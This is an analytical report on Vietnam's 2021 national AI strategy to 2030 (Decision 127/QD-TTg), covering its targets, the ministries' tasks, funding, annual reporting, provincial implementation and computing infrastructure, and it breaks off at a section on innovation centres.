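# Vietnam's 2021 National AI Strategy to 2030 (Decision 127/QD-TTg)

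## The 2021 decision: origins, legal force and targets

The government of Vietnam issued Decision 127/QD-TTg, a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) to 2030, on 26 January 2021. Its best-known aim was to put the country among the top four in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and the top fifty in the world, in AI research, development and application. It also called for national computing centres, centres for AI products and start-ups, and data that outside researchers could use, and it divided the work among 17 state bodies. On 28 August 2026 the government approved a newer strategy, Decision 1671/QD-TTg, which runs to 2030 with a vision to 2045 and has overtaken the 2021 decision.

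### What kind of document it is

"QD-TTg" stands for a decision (*quyết định*) of the Prime Minister (*Thủ tướng*). Such a decision is an executive act based on existing statutes, not a law passed by the National Assembly. The English translation from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application Through 2030* (2021), lists these statutes at the top: the 2015 Law on Organization of the Government, with its 2019 amendments, and the 2008 Law on High Technologies. The Minister of Science and Technology proposed the text. Deputy Prime Minister Vu Duc Dam signed it on the Prime Minister's behalf, and it took effect the same day.

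Article 3 of the decision requires ministers, the heads of other central agencies and the chairs of the provincial People's Committees (the provincial governments) to implement it. Research institutes and universities only have to draw up plans in line with the strategy and propose them to ministries and provinces.

The strategy imposes no duties on private companies. It mentions them as a source of funds, as partners in co-financed projects, and as parties that ministries should "encourage" to build data platforms or commission research from universities. It instructs ministries to draft separate legal documents on matters that would bind companies, such as privacy, data sharing and legal liability for AI. The strategy does bind ministries, but it sets no penalty for missing a target.

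### Where it came from

AI had been part of Vietnamese technology policy for a decade before the strategy. *The Analytical Report Towards a National Strategy of Artificial Intelligence* (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2021) traces it to a high-technology programme of December 2010 and to the national science strategy of 2012, which listed AI among many priority technologies.

The science ministry issued the first plan devoted to AI alone in October 2018, as its own programme. Decision 2910/QD-BKHCN, on AI research and development until 2025, called for mastery of the underlying science, commercial products under Vietnamese brands, shared data systems in fields from health to banking, and strong research groups. *Decision about Plan for AI R&D* (2025), an entry in the AI policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the plan as non-binding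 and now complete. The highlight it lists is a national AI forum with more than 2,000 participants, which is evidence of interest more than of research.

The Politburo, the leading body of Vietnam's Communist Party, added political backing on 27 September 2019, when it adopted Resolution 52-NQ/TW on taking an active part in the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the common name for the spread of digital and automated production. The resolution gave AI priority in national research programmes, alongside fields such as biotechnology, mechatronics and new energy technologies. The government turned the resolution into an action programme in April 2020, and Decision 127 cites that programme as one of its legal bases.

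Vu Duc Dam instructed the science ministry to write a strategy through a Government Office letter dated 26 December 2019. A group of AI experts had briefed him on the state of the field in 2018. The ministry gave the job to its Department of High Technology, with a steering committee of eight and an editorial team of 17, and the drafters finished their analytical report in 2020. Dam signed the strategy about thirteen months after commissioning it.

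### The drafters' diagnosis

The analytical report from the Ministry of Science and Technology assesses Vietnam's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Its best evidence of strength concerns research. Between 1996 and 2018, Vietnamese authors published 2,739 AI papers in the Scopus database, the fifth-highest total in ASEAN. Those papers made up about 5.3% of all Vietnamese publications in the database, the highest share in the region, and the yearly count rose from 134 in 2010 to 525 in 2018. Vietnam also ranked second in ASEAN for AI patent applications, with 372 filed worldwide, but only 17 of those were filed at its own patent office. For patents of all kinds, it ranked fifth.

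The drafters also pointed to a young population, 70% of it under 35, and to a digital economy that was among the two fastest-growing in ASEAN. They counted about 65 AI start-ups, some ten large technology companies working on AI and nearly ten venture funds. More than 50 universities taught AI-related subjects. State agencies had begun using AI to recognise faces and fingerprints at the main international airports and to read number plates, though the drafters called this use preliminary.

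AI specialists were scarcer than the university count suggests. The report counts over 1,600 researchers in AI-related fields, but only about 700 worked in Vietnam, and it classed about 300 as experts. Four large technology companies, FPT, CMC, Viettel and VNPT, had 26 AI staff with doctorates between them. They reported needing 75 at the time and 180 over the following five years. They also wanted 1,427 engineers immediately, but CMC alone accounted for 1,000 of those, so the total reflects one company's ambitions as much as the labour market.

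Public funding for AI was limited. From 2006 to 2020, the three main state science programmes spent about 169.2 billion dong on 96 AI projects. That is roughly 7.3 million US dollars, or half a million a year, at the exchange rate implied by the report's figures for the size of the economy. Total research and development spending across all fields was about 0.4% of gross domestic product.

The drafters called Vietnam's AI infrastructure "almost negligible". Ministries held data in separate, unconnected systems, and little of it was open. The country ranked 88th of 193 on the United Nations' e-government index and 108th of 176 on a global index of information technology. It had no national data strategy, no legal framework for AI and no standing agency in charge of AI.

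Much of the strategy, including its computing centres, open data and training institutions, addresses these gaps. Its overall ambition came instead from the drafters' comparison of four possible visions, one of which was to lead only among middle-income countries in AI talent and products. They recommended the option they described as "with high expectations", and Decision 127 adopted this vision of Vietnam as a centre for AI innovation in the region and the world.

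### Viewpoints and orientations

The decision opens with three guiding viewpoints. The first is that AI is a core technology of the Fourth Industrial Revolution and a source of productivity, competitiveness and growth. The second is that AI development should serve the country's economic, defence and scientific goals, with Vietnam first receiving foreign technology, then mastering it and eventually creating its own. The third is that investment should go to areas where Vietnam has an advantage, with a focus on defence and security, natural resources and the environment, and services to the public.

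Five strategic orientations follow:

- a legal framework for AI, centred on people and enterprises;
- data and computing infrastructure;
- an "ecosystem" of skilled people, institutions, research and new companies;
- wider use of AI in business and government;
- international cooperation.

### The targets

The table lists every numerical target in the Ministry of Science and Technology's translation of the decision. "National computing centre" is short for what the decision calls a national centre for big data storage and high-performance computing. High-performance computing uses many processors together for calculations too large for ordinary machines. An open data set is one that outside researchers and companies may use and link with other data sets.

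| Target | By 2025 | By 2030 | What it takes to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in ASEAN | Top 5 | Top 4 | A ranking; the decision names none |
| Rank in the world | Top 60 | Top 50 | A ranking; the decision names none |
| AI brands with regional prestige | 5 | 10 | A definition of prestige; the decision has none |
| National computing centres | 1 | 3 | A count |
| National AI innovation centres | 2 | 3 | A count, once someone defines the centres |
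| Key AI research and training institutions, new or upgraded | 10 | No figure | A count, once someone lists the institutions |
| Open data sets | No figure | 50 | A count |
| Institutions in ASEAN's leading 20 for AI research and training | No figure | At least 1 | A ranking; the decision names none |

In March 2021, the government's portal, VGP, published an English translation, *National Strategy On R&D and Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that mistranslates the 2030 target of ten brands as "10 renowned AI centers". The Vietnamese text uses *thương hiệu*, which means brand, and Vietnam Law Magazine's *National strategy for AI research and application approved* also lists ten brands.

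Of the targets that can be counted, the computing centres are the clearest, because the decision also names the three state bodies that must build them. The 50 open data sets are nearly as clear, provided that each is open and can be linked to others. The targets for innovation centres and the ten institutions are looser. Officials could reach either number by choosing what to include, because the decision never defines a national AI innovation centre, and an "upgraded" institution could mean a new laboratory or only a renamed department.

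**Some targets depend on an unnamed ranking or an undefined term.** The two headline targets, for Vietnam's rank in the world and in ASEAN, do not name a ranking, and whether Vietnam meets them depends on which one is used. Nguyễn, Nguyễn and colleagues (2021), members of the drafting group, set out the alternatives in their book about the strategy, *Trí tuệ nhân tạo* ("Artificial intelligence"). They write that nobody had yet proposed a comprehensive ranking of countries' AI development. By the number of AI papers in Scopus from 1996 to 2020, Vietnam ranked 47th in the world and fifth in ASEAN, so it had met the 2030 world target and the 2025 ASEAN target before the strategy began. Its second place for patent applications would have met the 2030 ASEAN target as well.

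The drafters relied instead on the Government AI Readiness Index of Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, which they considered relatively complete. Vietnam ranked 70th of 194 countries in the 2019 index, behind five other ASEAN members (Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Indonesia). This looks like the baseline for the targets, since "top 60" and "top five" were plausible next steps from it. But the index measures how well prepared governments are to use AI in public services, while the target concerns research, development and application across the whole country. Stanford University's index is closer to that scope, with data on papers, patents, hiring and private investment, but its 2021 edition covered only 26 countries, not including Vietnam.

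Publishing a strategy also raises a country's score on the readiness index. As Nguyễn and colleagues explain, the 2020 edition scored each government out of 100 by averaging three pillars. One pillar, government, was the average of four dimensions, and one of those, "vision", depended only on whether the country had a national AI strategy. Vietnam had not published one, so it scored zero for vision and ranked 76th overall, seventh in ASEAN. Having a strategy would raise that dimension from 0 to 100, the government pillar by 25 points and the total by about 8.3, so Decision 127 could improve Vietnam's score before any ministry had carried out its tasks.

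As with the national ranks, the decision does not name the list to be used for the target of a place among ASEAN's leading 20 institutions. The analytical report states that no Vietnamese institution was in the region's top ten, but it does not name the list either. The decision also gives no test of regional prestige for the brands, such as sales abroad, awards or market share, so any well-known Vietnamese technology company with an AI product might qualify.

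Several of the decision's targets have no number, so Vietnam could make some progress on each without it being clear whether it had met them. By 2025 the state was to apply AI widely in public administration and online services, to cut processing times, staff, waiting and costs, and to manage large cities better. The number of AI start-ups and the total investment in them were also to rise. For 2030 the decision adds a high-quality AI workforce, a quick increase in scientific papers and patent applications, basic AI skills for ordinary workers, a network linking the country's data and computing centres, and the use of AI in defence, disaster response and epidemics. AI was also to help "a number of industries" grow.

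The drafters had proposed figures for many of the targets. The Ministry of Science and Technology's analytical report proposed using AI to shorten waiting times for online public services by 10%, and to reduce processing time in public administration by 20%, staff by 10% and costs by 20%. The workforce target was 500 AI specialists and 5,000 engineers by 2025, rising to 800 and 8,000 by 2030. Papers and patents were to grow by 20% a year, start-ups and investment by 10%, and every state management agency was to have databases that others could connect to and use. The final text omits all of these figures without explanation.

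Not all the changes went in that direction. The decision replaced the draft's 20 "world-class" brands with ten regional ones, a target that is easier to reach but no easier to verify. It specified three computing centres, where the draft had asked only for "a number of" them. The draft gave interim 2025 figures only for the workforce, whereas the decision set 2025 targets for the two ranks, the brands and both kinds of centre, and ordered a review of progress up to that year.

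## Ministries, money and annual reports

Decision 127 gives each of 17 state bodies a list of tasks for meeting the strategy's targets, but the lists vary widely in length. In the Ministry of Science and Technology's translation, that ministry's own tasks run to more than a page, while the labour and justice ministries have one sentence each.

### The 17 bodies and their tasks

| Function | Body | Main tasks |
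|---|---|---|
| Coordination and research | Ministry of Science and Technology | Lead the strategy; fund research groups and laboratories; run a national research programme |
| Data rules and standards | Ministry of Information and Communications | Regulate data sharing; list the databases that agencies must share or open; set technical standards |
| Defence and policing | Ministry of National Defence | Build a computing centre; use AI in weapons, tactical planning and disaster response |
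| Defence and policing | Ministry of Public Security | Build a computing centre; use AI in immigration control and against high-tech crime |
| Computing | Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology | Build a computing centre |
| Education and retraining | Ministry of Education and Training | Teach AI skills to young people; add AI and data analysis to degree courses |
| Education and retraining | Ministry of Labour, Invalids and Social Affairs | Advise and train workers who want to change occupation |
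| Investment and finance | Ministry of Planning and Investment | Draft rules to attract venture capital and foreign technology companies |
| Investment and finance | Ministry of Finance | Arrange funds for the strategy; promote AI in finance |
| Liability law | Ministry of Justice | Draft rules on legal liability for AI |
| Sector uses | Ministry of Industry and Trade | Share industrial data; promote AI in factories and online shopping |
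| Sector uses | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Development | Share farm data; promote AI in high-tech farming |
| Sector uses | Ministry of Health | Share health data; develop AI for remote diagnosis, treatment and drug production |
| Sector uses | Ministry of Transport | Promote AI for detecting vehicles and speeding, planning routes and warning drivers |
| Sector uses | Ministry of Natural Resources and Environment | Promote AI for surveying land and monitoring pollution |
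| Sector uses | Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism | Promote AI for digitising heritage and advising tourists |
| Sector uses | State Bank of Vietnam | Promote AI for forecasting loan demand, detecting fraud and answering customers |

Most of the tasks begin with a verb such as "promote", "encourage" or "step up", and few lead to a product that anyone could inspect. For example, one bank's chatbot would arguably satisfy part of the State Bank's list. The exceptions are the computing centres and, to a lesser degree, the data sets that the industry, agriculture and health ministries must collect, standardise and share.

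The strategy does not assign its headline targets to any particular body. None of the 17 lists mentions Vietnam's rank in ASEAN or the world, so only the science ministry, as overall coordinator, could be asked about it. That ministry must also "step up" the building of innovation centres and Vietnamese AI brands, but its list omits the target numbers for both.

Six of the 17 bodies no longer exist, because a government reorganisation took effect on 1 March 2025:

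- The Ministry of Science and Technology absorbed the Ministry of Information and Communications.
- The Ministry of Finance absorbed the Ministry of Planning and Investment.
- The agriculture and environment ministries became a single Ministry of Agriculture and Environment.
- The Ministry of Construction took over transport.
- The Ministry of Home Affairs took over labour policy, while vocational training went to the education ministry.

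That left 14 bodies with the work of 17. The change at the science ministry matters most for the strategy because that ministry now has the two longest task lists. Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ's *Chuyển đổi số quốc gia tháng 3 năm 2025* (2025), the ministry's report for March 2025, already covers digital transformation nationwide, which had been the information ministry's responsibility.

### Legal tasks and AI risk

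Decision 127 splits the drafting of AI law among four ministries. The science ministry covers industrial property, such as patents. The information ministry covers electronic transactions, data sharing, technical standards and sandboxes for testing new products under separate rules. The public security ministry covers privacy, human rights, public order and cyber security, and the justice ministry covers legal liability.

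The split follows each ministry's existing field, which made the tasks easy to assign. But none of the four has a deadline, and the split left nobody in charge of AI law as a whole. If a hospital's diagnostic software harmed a patient, liability would fall to Justice, the patient's data to Public Security and the software's technical standard to the information ministry. The health ministry, which knows hospitals best, has no legal task.

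The decision says little else about the risks of AI. One of its orientations is that AI development should avoid "abuse of technology" and harm to lawful rights. Another is that data sharing should not leak personal data, and the police must find ways to combat crimes that use AI. The decision does not set risk categories or require systems to be tested before use or overseen by humans. The defence ministry's list includes "smart" equipment and ammunition, with no limits on such uses. More detailed rules came only with the Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed on 10 December 2025 and which took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*.

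### The five programmes

An appendix to the decision lists five programmes and projects, all with the same period, 2020 to 2030.

| Programme or project | Lead body in 2021 | Supporting bodies |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality AI workforce | Education and Training | Science, information and labour ministries |
| Three national computing centres | National Defence, Public Security and the Academy of Science and Technology | Information and science ministries |
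| National AI research programme | Science and Technology | Related ministries and agencies |
| Support for AI companies | Information and Communications | Science ministry |
| Open data sets for AI research | Science and Technology | Related ministries and agencies |

Since the 2025 mergers, the science ministry has led three of the five.

**Training.** More than five years after Decision 127, on 11 August 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Le Tien Chau signed Decision 1528/QD-TTg, a national programme for the AI workforce. Vietnam Law Magazine's *National programme on AI human resources development approved* lists its main targets for 2030:

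- basic AI skills for at least 80% of school pupils and vocational students, and for all students in higher education;
- at least 50,000 people with degrees who can apply AI in key sectors;
- at least 10,000 highly qualified AI staff, including 1,500 specialists able to master core technologies;
- at least ten advanced centres for AI training and research, and 25 universities serving as hubs.

The programme also covers the existing workforce. *Gov't approves national program for AI human resources development through 2030* (Thuy Dung, 2026) reports targets of in-depth training for 100,000 teachers and education managers and basic training for about 10 million workers.

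It is less clear whether this is the project promised in 2021. The subject and the 2030 end date match, and the education minister reported on the programme at a government meeting on 3 December 2026, which fits the lead role that the 2021 appendix gave to the education ministry. But *Triển khai chương trình đào tạo nhân lực AI đồng bộ* (2026), in the government's online newspaper Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, presents the programme as a way of carrying out two newer Communist Party resolutions, No. 57 on science and technology and No. 71 on education, and does not mention Decision 127 in its account of the programme's origins. Decision 1528 probably serves the same purpose as the 2021 project but did not develop from it. The government approved it only 17 days before Decision 1671, the new national strategy.

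The new programme also restores numerical workforce targets, which the 2021 decision had dropped. Its figures for the most qualified group are similar to those the drafters once proposed for 2030. The target year is slightly uncertain, since the December report dates several of these targets to 2035. The same newspaper's report from the day of signing, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Phát triển nhân lực trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), gives 2030, as do the other accounts from August, so 2030 is more likely to be correct.

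Schools across the country began teaching AI in the 2026–27 school year, with 12 periods a year for each class, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Triển khai giáo dục AI cho học sinh phổ thông* (2026). This is close to what the 2021 decision assigned to the education ministry, though 12 periods a year can only be an introduction. Decision 2146/QD-TTg selects ten higher-education institutions to develop specialised AI training centres between 2026 and 2030. Báo Văn Hóa's *10 trường đại học, học viện phát triển trung tâm đào tạo* (2026) gives their joint target as 10,000 learners and 50 applied products.

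Decision 127 describes the national research programme in more detail than the other programmes. The science ministry was to combine it with postgraduate training, so that the projects would also produce researchers. It was to fund basic research and reverse engineering (taking existing technology apart to learn how it works), and then products that use data particular to Vietnam. The priority technologies included language processing, computer vision, robots and self-driving vehicles. The ministry was to start in fields where data and domestic demand already existed and turn to foreign markets later. The decision sets no targets for the number of projects, researchers or products.

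The appendix places support for AI companies inside the national digital transformation programme, so no separate scheme was needed. The information ministry was to draft incentives, provide technical infrastructure and encourage large technology groups to build open data and software platforms. Sharing a programme makes the results hard to isolate, because a grant to a software company could count as support for AI, for digital transformation or for both.

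### Who pays

Article 2 lists the state budget, companies, international donations and other lawful funds as sources of money. It gives no total, annual amount or share for each source. For the state's part, ministries and provinces must estimate the cost of their own tasks under the ordinary budget rules. They may also include those tasks in other national programmes that already have funding.

Ministries that were given AI tasks in 2021 received no money for them. Each had to include the work in its own budget request, where AI competed with everything else the ministry did. The transport ministry, for instance, would have had to weigh spending on vehicle-detection software against spending on roads. The finance ministry had a duty to "balance and arrange funds" but no fixed sum to distribute. The arrangement favoured bodies that already had large technology budgets and gave the others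 a reason to relabel existing projects as AI.

Cities and provinces worked under the same rule. The Ho Chi Minh City People's Committee's AI plan, *Thúc đẩy nghiên cứu và phát triển trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2023), has a one-sentence funding section that mentions the state budget and "other lawful sources". The city's finance department was to arrange money each year as the budget allowed.

Public records contain little information on actual spending. The OECD policy register's entry for the *National Strategy on R&D and Application of AI* lists the annual budget as "Not applicable" and private funding as "No". Because the decision relies on company money, the entry is weak evidence of what anyone spent. The drafters' total for state AI projects stops at 2020, before the strategy began. Without a comparable figure for later years, it is impossible to tell whether the decision raised public spending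 on AI.

VietnamPlus' *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund* reports that the government has since planned a national AI development fund, which the science ministry is to set up for 2026–2027 under Decision 367/QD-TTg, on carrying out the AI law.

### The reporting chain

Each ministry and province must report to the science ministry on its work before 15 December every year. The science ministry combines the reports into one for the Prime Minister. It must also organise a preliminary review of progress up to 2025 and use it to choose priorities for 2026 to 2030.

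The decision sets no common indicators for these reports, does not require anyone to publish them, and does not provide for an outside evaluator. Ministries assess their own work, and the ministry that compiles the results has the longest task list. The strategy's entry in the OECD register is marked "No" under "Evaluated", and a newer OECD entry is also marked "No" on whether evaluation results are public.

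The preliminary review began when the science ministry wrote to provinces on 19 November 2025, less than four weeks before the annual deadline, to ask how they had carried out the strategy up to 2025. The ministry had already been working on changes to the strategy for months. A draft decision to amend it, Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Sửa đổi, bổ sung Chiến lược quốc gia về nghiên cứu* (2025), dates from May, so it could not have been based on the provinces' answers.

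### Quang Ngai: one province's report

A report from Quang Ngai, a province on the central coast, is an example of what the ministry received. The province issued its plan for the strategy, No. 83, on 4 June 2021, a little over four months after Decision 127. Its Department of Science and Technology (Sở Khoa học và Công nghệ Quảng Ngãi) signed the report on the results, *Kết quả thực hiện Chiến lược quốc gia về nghiên cứu* (2025), on 12 December 2025, only 18 days after asking other provincial offices for their contributions.

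The ministry had asked about progress up to 2025, but the report mostly covers 2025 alone. It does not compare results with targets or give a figure for AI spending. Quang Ngai merged with neighbouring Kon Tum in July 2025, so the report's figures cover a larger province than the one that wrote the plan.

Training accounts for the largest numbers. On 28 July 2025, the province taught 8,000 officials and public employees to use AI at the launch of a mass digital literacy campaign, though a session that large cannot have covered much in depth. The province's online learning portal and a class on 14 November taught general digital skills. The portal had 81,935 accounts, 37,293 held by public employees and 44,642 by residents, and the class drew nearly 5,970 people.

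The report describes some real uses of AI. The province is installing AI cameras in forests at high risk of fire and connecting them to a monitoring centre. It has told departments to issue rules for officials who use chatbots, and some officials use AI to draft documents and look up information. Local bank branches use AI to verify customers' identities, flag suspicious transactions and score loan applications, but these look more like products of national banks than results of a provincial plan.

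Many other entries describe ordinary digitisation:

- electronic medical records at all 36 of the province's hospitals and clinics;
- digital files on 269 historical sites;
- QR codes at 15 points in the Son My memorial site;
- 26 automatic stations that monitor waste water and emissions;
- an online marketplace for local products, and the spread of parcel delivery services.

Such projects can produce data that AI might later use, and some clearly help residents, but the report lists them under headings about promoting AI. Those headings largely follow the sector tasks in Decision 127, including farming, transport, tourism and health, and a department with no AI projects could still fill its section. A national total built from reports like this one would overstate the use of AI.

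According to the report, Quang Ngai had still attracted no domestic or foreign investment projects in AI or data science, and most of its companies were small or very small, with little money for new technology. The report counts 2,725 digital technology companies among the province's 6,900 businesses, but the count is based on registered industry codes, and the report describes digital transformation among small and medium-sized companies as still low. The department asked the science ministry to help local companies join its technology programmes, and asked other ministries to steer AI investors towards the province. For its own part, it proposed continuing with the 2021 plan.

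### Ho Chi Minh City: growth rates and quarterly reports

Ho Chi Minh City, the country's largest city, started from a stronger position and wrote more specific plans. It approved its own AI programme, Decision 575, on 23 February 2021, four weeks after the national strategy. The plan that the city's People's Committee signed in December 2023 cites that programme as its legal basis and does not cite Decision 127.

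The 2023 plan set these targets:

- 20% more scientific works, patents and software copyrights on AI each year;
- 10% more AI start-ups and digital companies each year, with rising investment;
- 10% more qualified AI staff each year;
- five AI products for the city's main industries by 2025, and 20 by 2030;
- some use of AI in every city department and district by 2030.

The rates for research output and start-ups match the ones cut from the draft national strategy. They are easier to check than anything in Quang Ngai's report, but the plan gives no starting figures, so it is unclear how many start-ups 10% growth would mean. The plan also offered companies more direct help than the national decision did. Special powers that the National Assembly granted the city in 2023 allowed it to pay the costs of incubating AI start-up projects without asking for the money back.

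Ho Chi Minh City's agencies had to report by 25 November each year, about three weeks before the national deadline. In June 2025 the city's work plan, Ủy ban nhân dân Thành phố Hồ Chí Minh's *Triển khai Chương trình "Nghiên cứu và phát triển ứng dụng* (2025), switched the bodies leading its main AI tasks to quarterly reports. By then the city had also merged its science and information departments, as the national government had done with the ministries. The science department now ran the annual AI Challenge contest and the data-sharing work, both of which the information department had led in the 2023 plan.

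The 2025 plan gives each task a lead body, an expected output and a date, usually the last quarter of the year. Some outputs are easy to count, such as three to five AI start-ups working at the city's start-up centre and about ten AI courses for public employees. Others are only paperwork: a feasibility study for a computing system, a survey of what agencies need, and approval of a revised version of the AI programme. For training students, the plan lists the expected output as "the number of students trained" but gives no figure.

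## Computing centres, innovation centres and open data

By December 2026, the clearest result of Decision 127's infrastructure plans was the National Data Centre, whose first site the Ministry of Public Security opened in Hanoi in August 2025. Most of the centre's known work is storing and sharing government records, and in July 2026 the government still listed high-performance computing there as a goal for 2030, so it may not meet the target of one computing centre by 2025. It is unknown how many innovation centres and open data sets count towards the targets.

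### What the computing centres were for

The strategy gives the same one-sentence task to the defence ministry, the public security ministry and the Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology. In the translation by Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, each must build a national centre for big data storage and high-performance computing, with cloud and fog computing. Cloud computing runs programs on distant machines over a network, while fog computing does some of the processing close to the devices that collect the data. The task does not specify how many processors the centres should have or who may use them.

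The information ministry had to devise the arrangements for linking the centres into the shared network planned for 2030.

A data centre can provide both storage and computing, but the two have different requirements. A population register needs disks, backup copies and tight security. Training a large AI model requires many graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once, running together for days or weeks. A centre equipped mainly for storage therefore does little to help a university that is short of processors.

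That shortage was still serious three years into the strategy, although the science ministry's 2021 implementation plan, Decision 1678/QD-BKHCN, had focused on big data infrastructure. *Developing high-performance computing infrastructure* (2024), an article the ministry republished from the newspaper Nhân Dân, reports that in September 2024 only a few public institutions and large companies had suitable equipment. Most other organisations that wanted to train new models rented machines abroad and sent their data there. The cost kept rental periods short and models small, and an expert quoted in the article considered the risk of data leaks very high.

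Meanwhile, some state-funded equipment was underused. Universities and companies wanted to share it, but no mechanism allowed them to, and the operators had no way to charge outside users for electricity and upkeep. The article concludes that Vietnam's AI infrastructure was "both lacking and redundant". The country needed rules on access and payment as well as new buildings.

### The National Data Centre

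The government approved the National Data Centre in Resolution 175/NQ-CP of 30 October 2023, almost three years after Decision 127. On 25 February 2025, the Ministry of Public Security announced the body that runs the centre, according to the ministry's *National Data Center Party Organization holds first Party Congress for 2025–2030 term* (2025). The first site, National Data Centre No. 1, opened in the Hoa Lac Hi-Tech Park on 18 August 2025 after nearly two years of construction. It covers more than 20 hectares and has 1,300 server racks, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam launches national data center in Hanoi, among SE Asia’s largest* (2025).

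Resolution 175 gives the Centre a different role from the one in Decision 127. VGP's *National Data Center No. 1 opens in Ha Noi* (2025) says the Centre must collect, synchronise, store, share and analyse data from state agencies. It keeps a database on people and a general database that draws on other databases across the country, and it provides infrastructure to agencies that need it. At the opening, officials presented 21 digital platforms and products, including the national public service portal, an information system for the Prime Minister and a data marketplace. VGP's account does not mention processors for training AI.

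The Centre's work since then has followed the resolution. At a meeting on 23 December 2025, its managers reviewed the year and set tasks for 2026. *National Data Center rolls out work plan for 2026* (Thanh Luan, 2025) lists standardising databases, simplifying public services and keeping information systems secure, but not AI computing.

The published measurements don't show how much computing the site can do. *National Data Center requested to master core technologies* (2026), from Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security, cites three international certificates: Uptime Tier IV, TIA-942-C Rated 4 and LEED Gold. The first two concern the site's ability to keep running when equipment fails, and LEED concerns environmental design. The number of racks doesn't show computing capacity either, since a rack can hold disks or graphics processors. The ministry's account gives no processor count.

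Some evidence suggests that the Centre does more than store data. On 3 December 2026 Nguyen Thanh Trung, head of the science ministry's Telecommunications Authority, said that Vietnam had ten AI data centres and named the National Data Centre among their operators, alongside the telecommunications groups Viettel and VNPT. But VietNamNet's *Vietnam now has 10 AI data centres* (2026) does not explain what makes a data centre an AI data centre, or connect the ten to the 2021 target of three. Trung's capacity figure of about 373 megawatts is the designed electrical power of all 42 data centres in the country, so it does not indicate how much AI computing any of them offers.

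Decision 1308/QD-TTg of 18 July 2026 (Prime Minister of Vietnam, *Chiến lược dữ liệu quốc gia giai đoạn 2026*, 2026) sets out a national data strategy for 2026 to 2030. One target is to finish setting up high-performance computing and AI infrastructure at the National Data Centre by 2030, so the computing part was still incomplete eleven months after the site opened. If officials count the site towards the 2025 target, they met the deadline for storage but probably not for high-performance computing.

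Under Decision 1308, the state must also issue rules for shared computing by 2030 and give access to every state agency, research institute and "eligible" organisation, including for training AI models. The strategy does not define eligibility, so private universities and start-ups cannot tell from the text whether they would qualify. It is unknown whether any outside researcher already uses the Centre's processors.

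### The defence ministry and the Academy

It is unknown whether the defence ministry has built its centre. The closest candidates belong to Viettel, which the military runs. TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, placed the Viettel AI Platform 60th in June 2026. The system dates from 2026, uses Nvidia H200 graphics processors and reached 40.21 petaflops, or about 40 million billion calculations a second. The ranking measures how fast a computer solves a large set of equations using very precise numbers. AI training usually uses less precise numbers, so the score is only a rough guide to the system's value for AI.

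Viettel has also installed an Nvidia DGX B200 at its technical centre in Hoa Lac. The machine has eight graphics processors, according to VOV's *Viettel launches Vietnam’s first Nvidia DGX B200 supercomputer for AI development*, which calls it a supercomputer. Eight processors are far too few for a national centre on their own. The group's Hoa Lac 2 data centre uses H200 processors too, according to Vietnam News Agency's *Hoa Lac 2 becomes first Asia Pacific AI data centre meeting*.

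Neither TOP500 nor VOV identifies these systems as the defence ministry's national centre. Viettel's AI services arm uses the B200 to train and deploy models, which is a commercial purpose even though Viettel belongs to the military. The defence ministry could report progress by counting Viettel's machines as the centre, but researchers would benefit only if they could get time on them at an affordable price.

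Decision 1308 separately calls for "defence data infrastructure" to store, share and analyse defence data. This is a narrower purpose than in Decision 127, which included the defence ministry's centre in a network for AI development in general.

The Academy's centre is equally uncertain. In 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee moved the Academy out of the government and under its own authority, and the Politburo set out the Academy's new functions on 30 March. Decision 127 bound the heads of government agencies, so it is unclear who would now make the Academy carry out its task. The Academy's magazine, *Bản tin Khoa học Công nghệ* (2026), lists the duties of the Academy's president, which include overseeing AI research and building large databases in the natural sciences, but not a national computing centre.

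### From three builders to one

Decision 1308 also calls for three national centres by 2030, but they are different from the three in Decision 127. All are National Data Centres under Resolution 175. The Ministry of Public Security leads that whole project, as well as the shared national infrastructure for computing and AI. Other ministries must use these facilities and limit "scattered, duplicate" investment of their own.

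Officials could therefore report three national centres in 2030 even if the defence ministry and the Academy had built nothing. It is also unclear whether all three sites will offer AI computing. Viet Nam News' *National Data Strategy approved to drive AI, digital economy development* (2026) reports that they will, but the decision provides for high-performance computing only "at the National Data Centre", without naming a site.

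The new plan keeps the idea of a shared network. The public security ministry aims to spread data and computing facilities across the country by 2030 and run them to common standards. Decision 1308 adds real-time data links between the centres and a study of a strategic backup site for disasters and war. One operator can enforce common standards more easily than three separate institutions could. But researchers would depend for computing time on a police ministry whose first duties are not research.

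In December 2025 the science ministry presented its own project for a high-performance computing centre for AI, which would run from 2026 to 2035 and cost 7,500 billion dong, a little under 300 million US dollars. That is about 44 times what the three main state science programmes spent on AI projects between 2006 and 2020. VietNamNet reported that Tran Minh Tuan, deputy director of one of the ministry's institutes, put the country's total AI infrastructure capacity in 2024 at only about 51 megawatts.

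The project would start with a pilot in 2026–2027, expand in 2028–2030 and finish by 2035. Its goals include having 1,000 specialists in AI and high-performance computing, and ranking among ASEAN's top three for computing capacity. The ministry expected shared machines to save companies and research bodies more than $100 million a year. Whether the government approved the project is unknown.

The ministry made the proposal four months after National Data Centre No. 1 opened, so its officials evidently did not think the new site had met the need for AI computing. Since July 2026, the instruction to avoid duplicate investment has made a centre outside the National Data Centre harder to justify.

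### Innovation centres

None of the five programmes in Decision 127's appendix covers the innovation centres, so no body has a project to build them, with named partners and a timeframe. The science ministry has only a general duty to speed up their construction.

The decision also does not specify who will pay for the centres. It requires the science ministry to make wide use of public-private partnerships and joint sponsorship for AI training, research and application centres. A company could therefore fund most of a "national" centre, or a ministry could give that name to a body it already funds.

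Which centres officials count is unknown. At least three organisations could qualify, depending on the definition:

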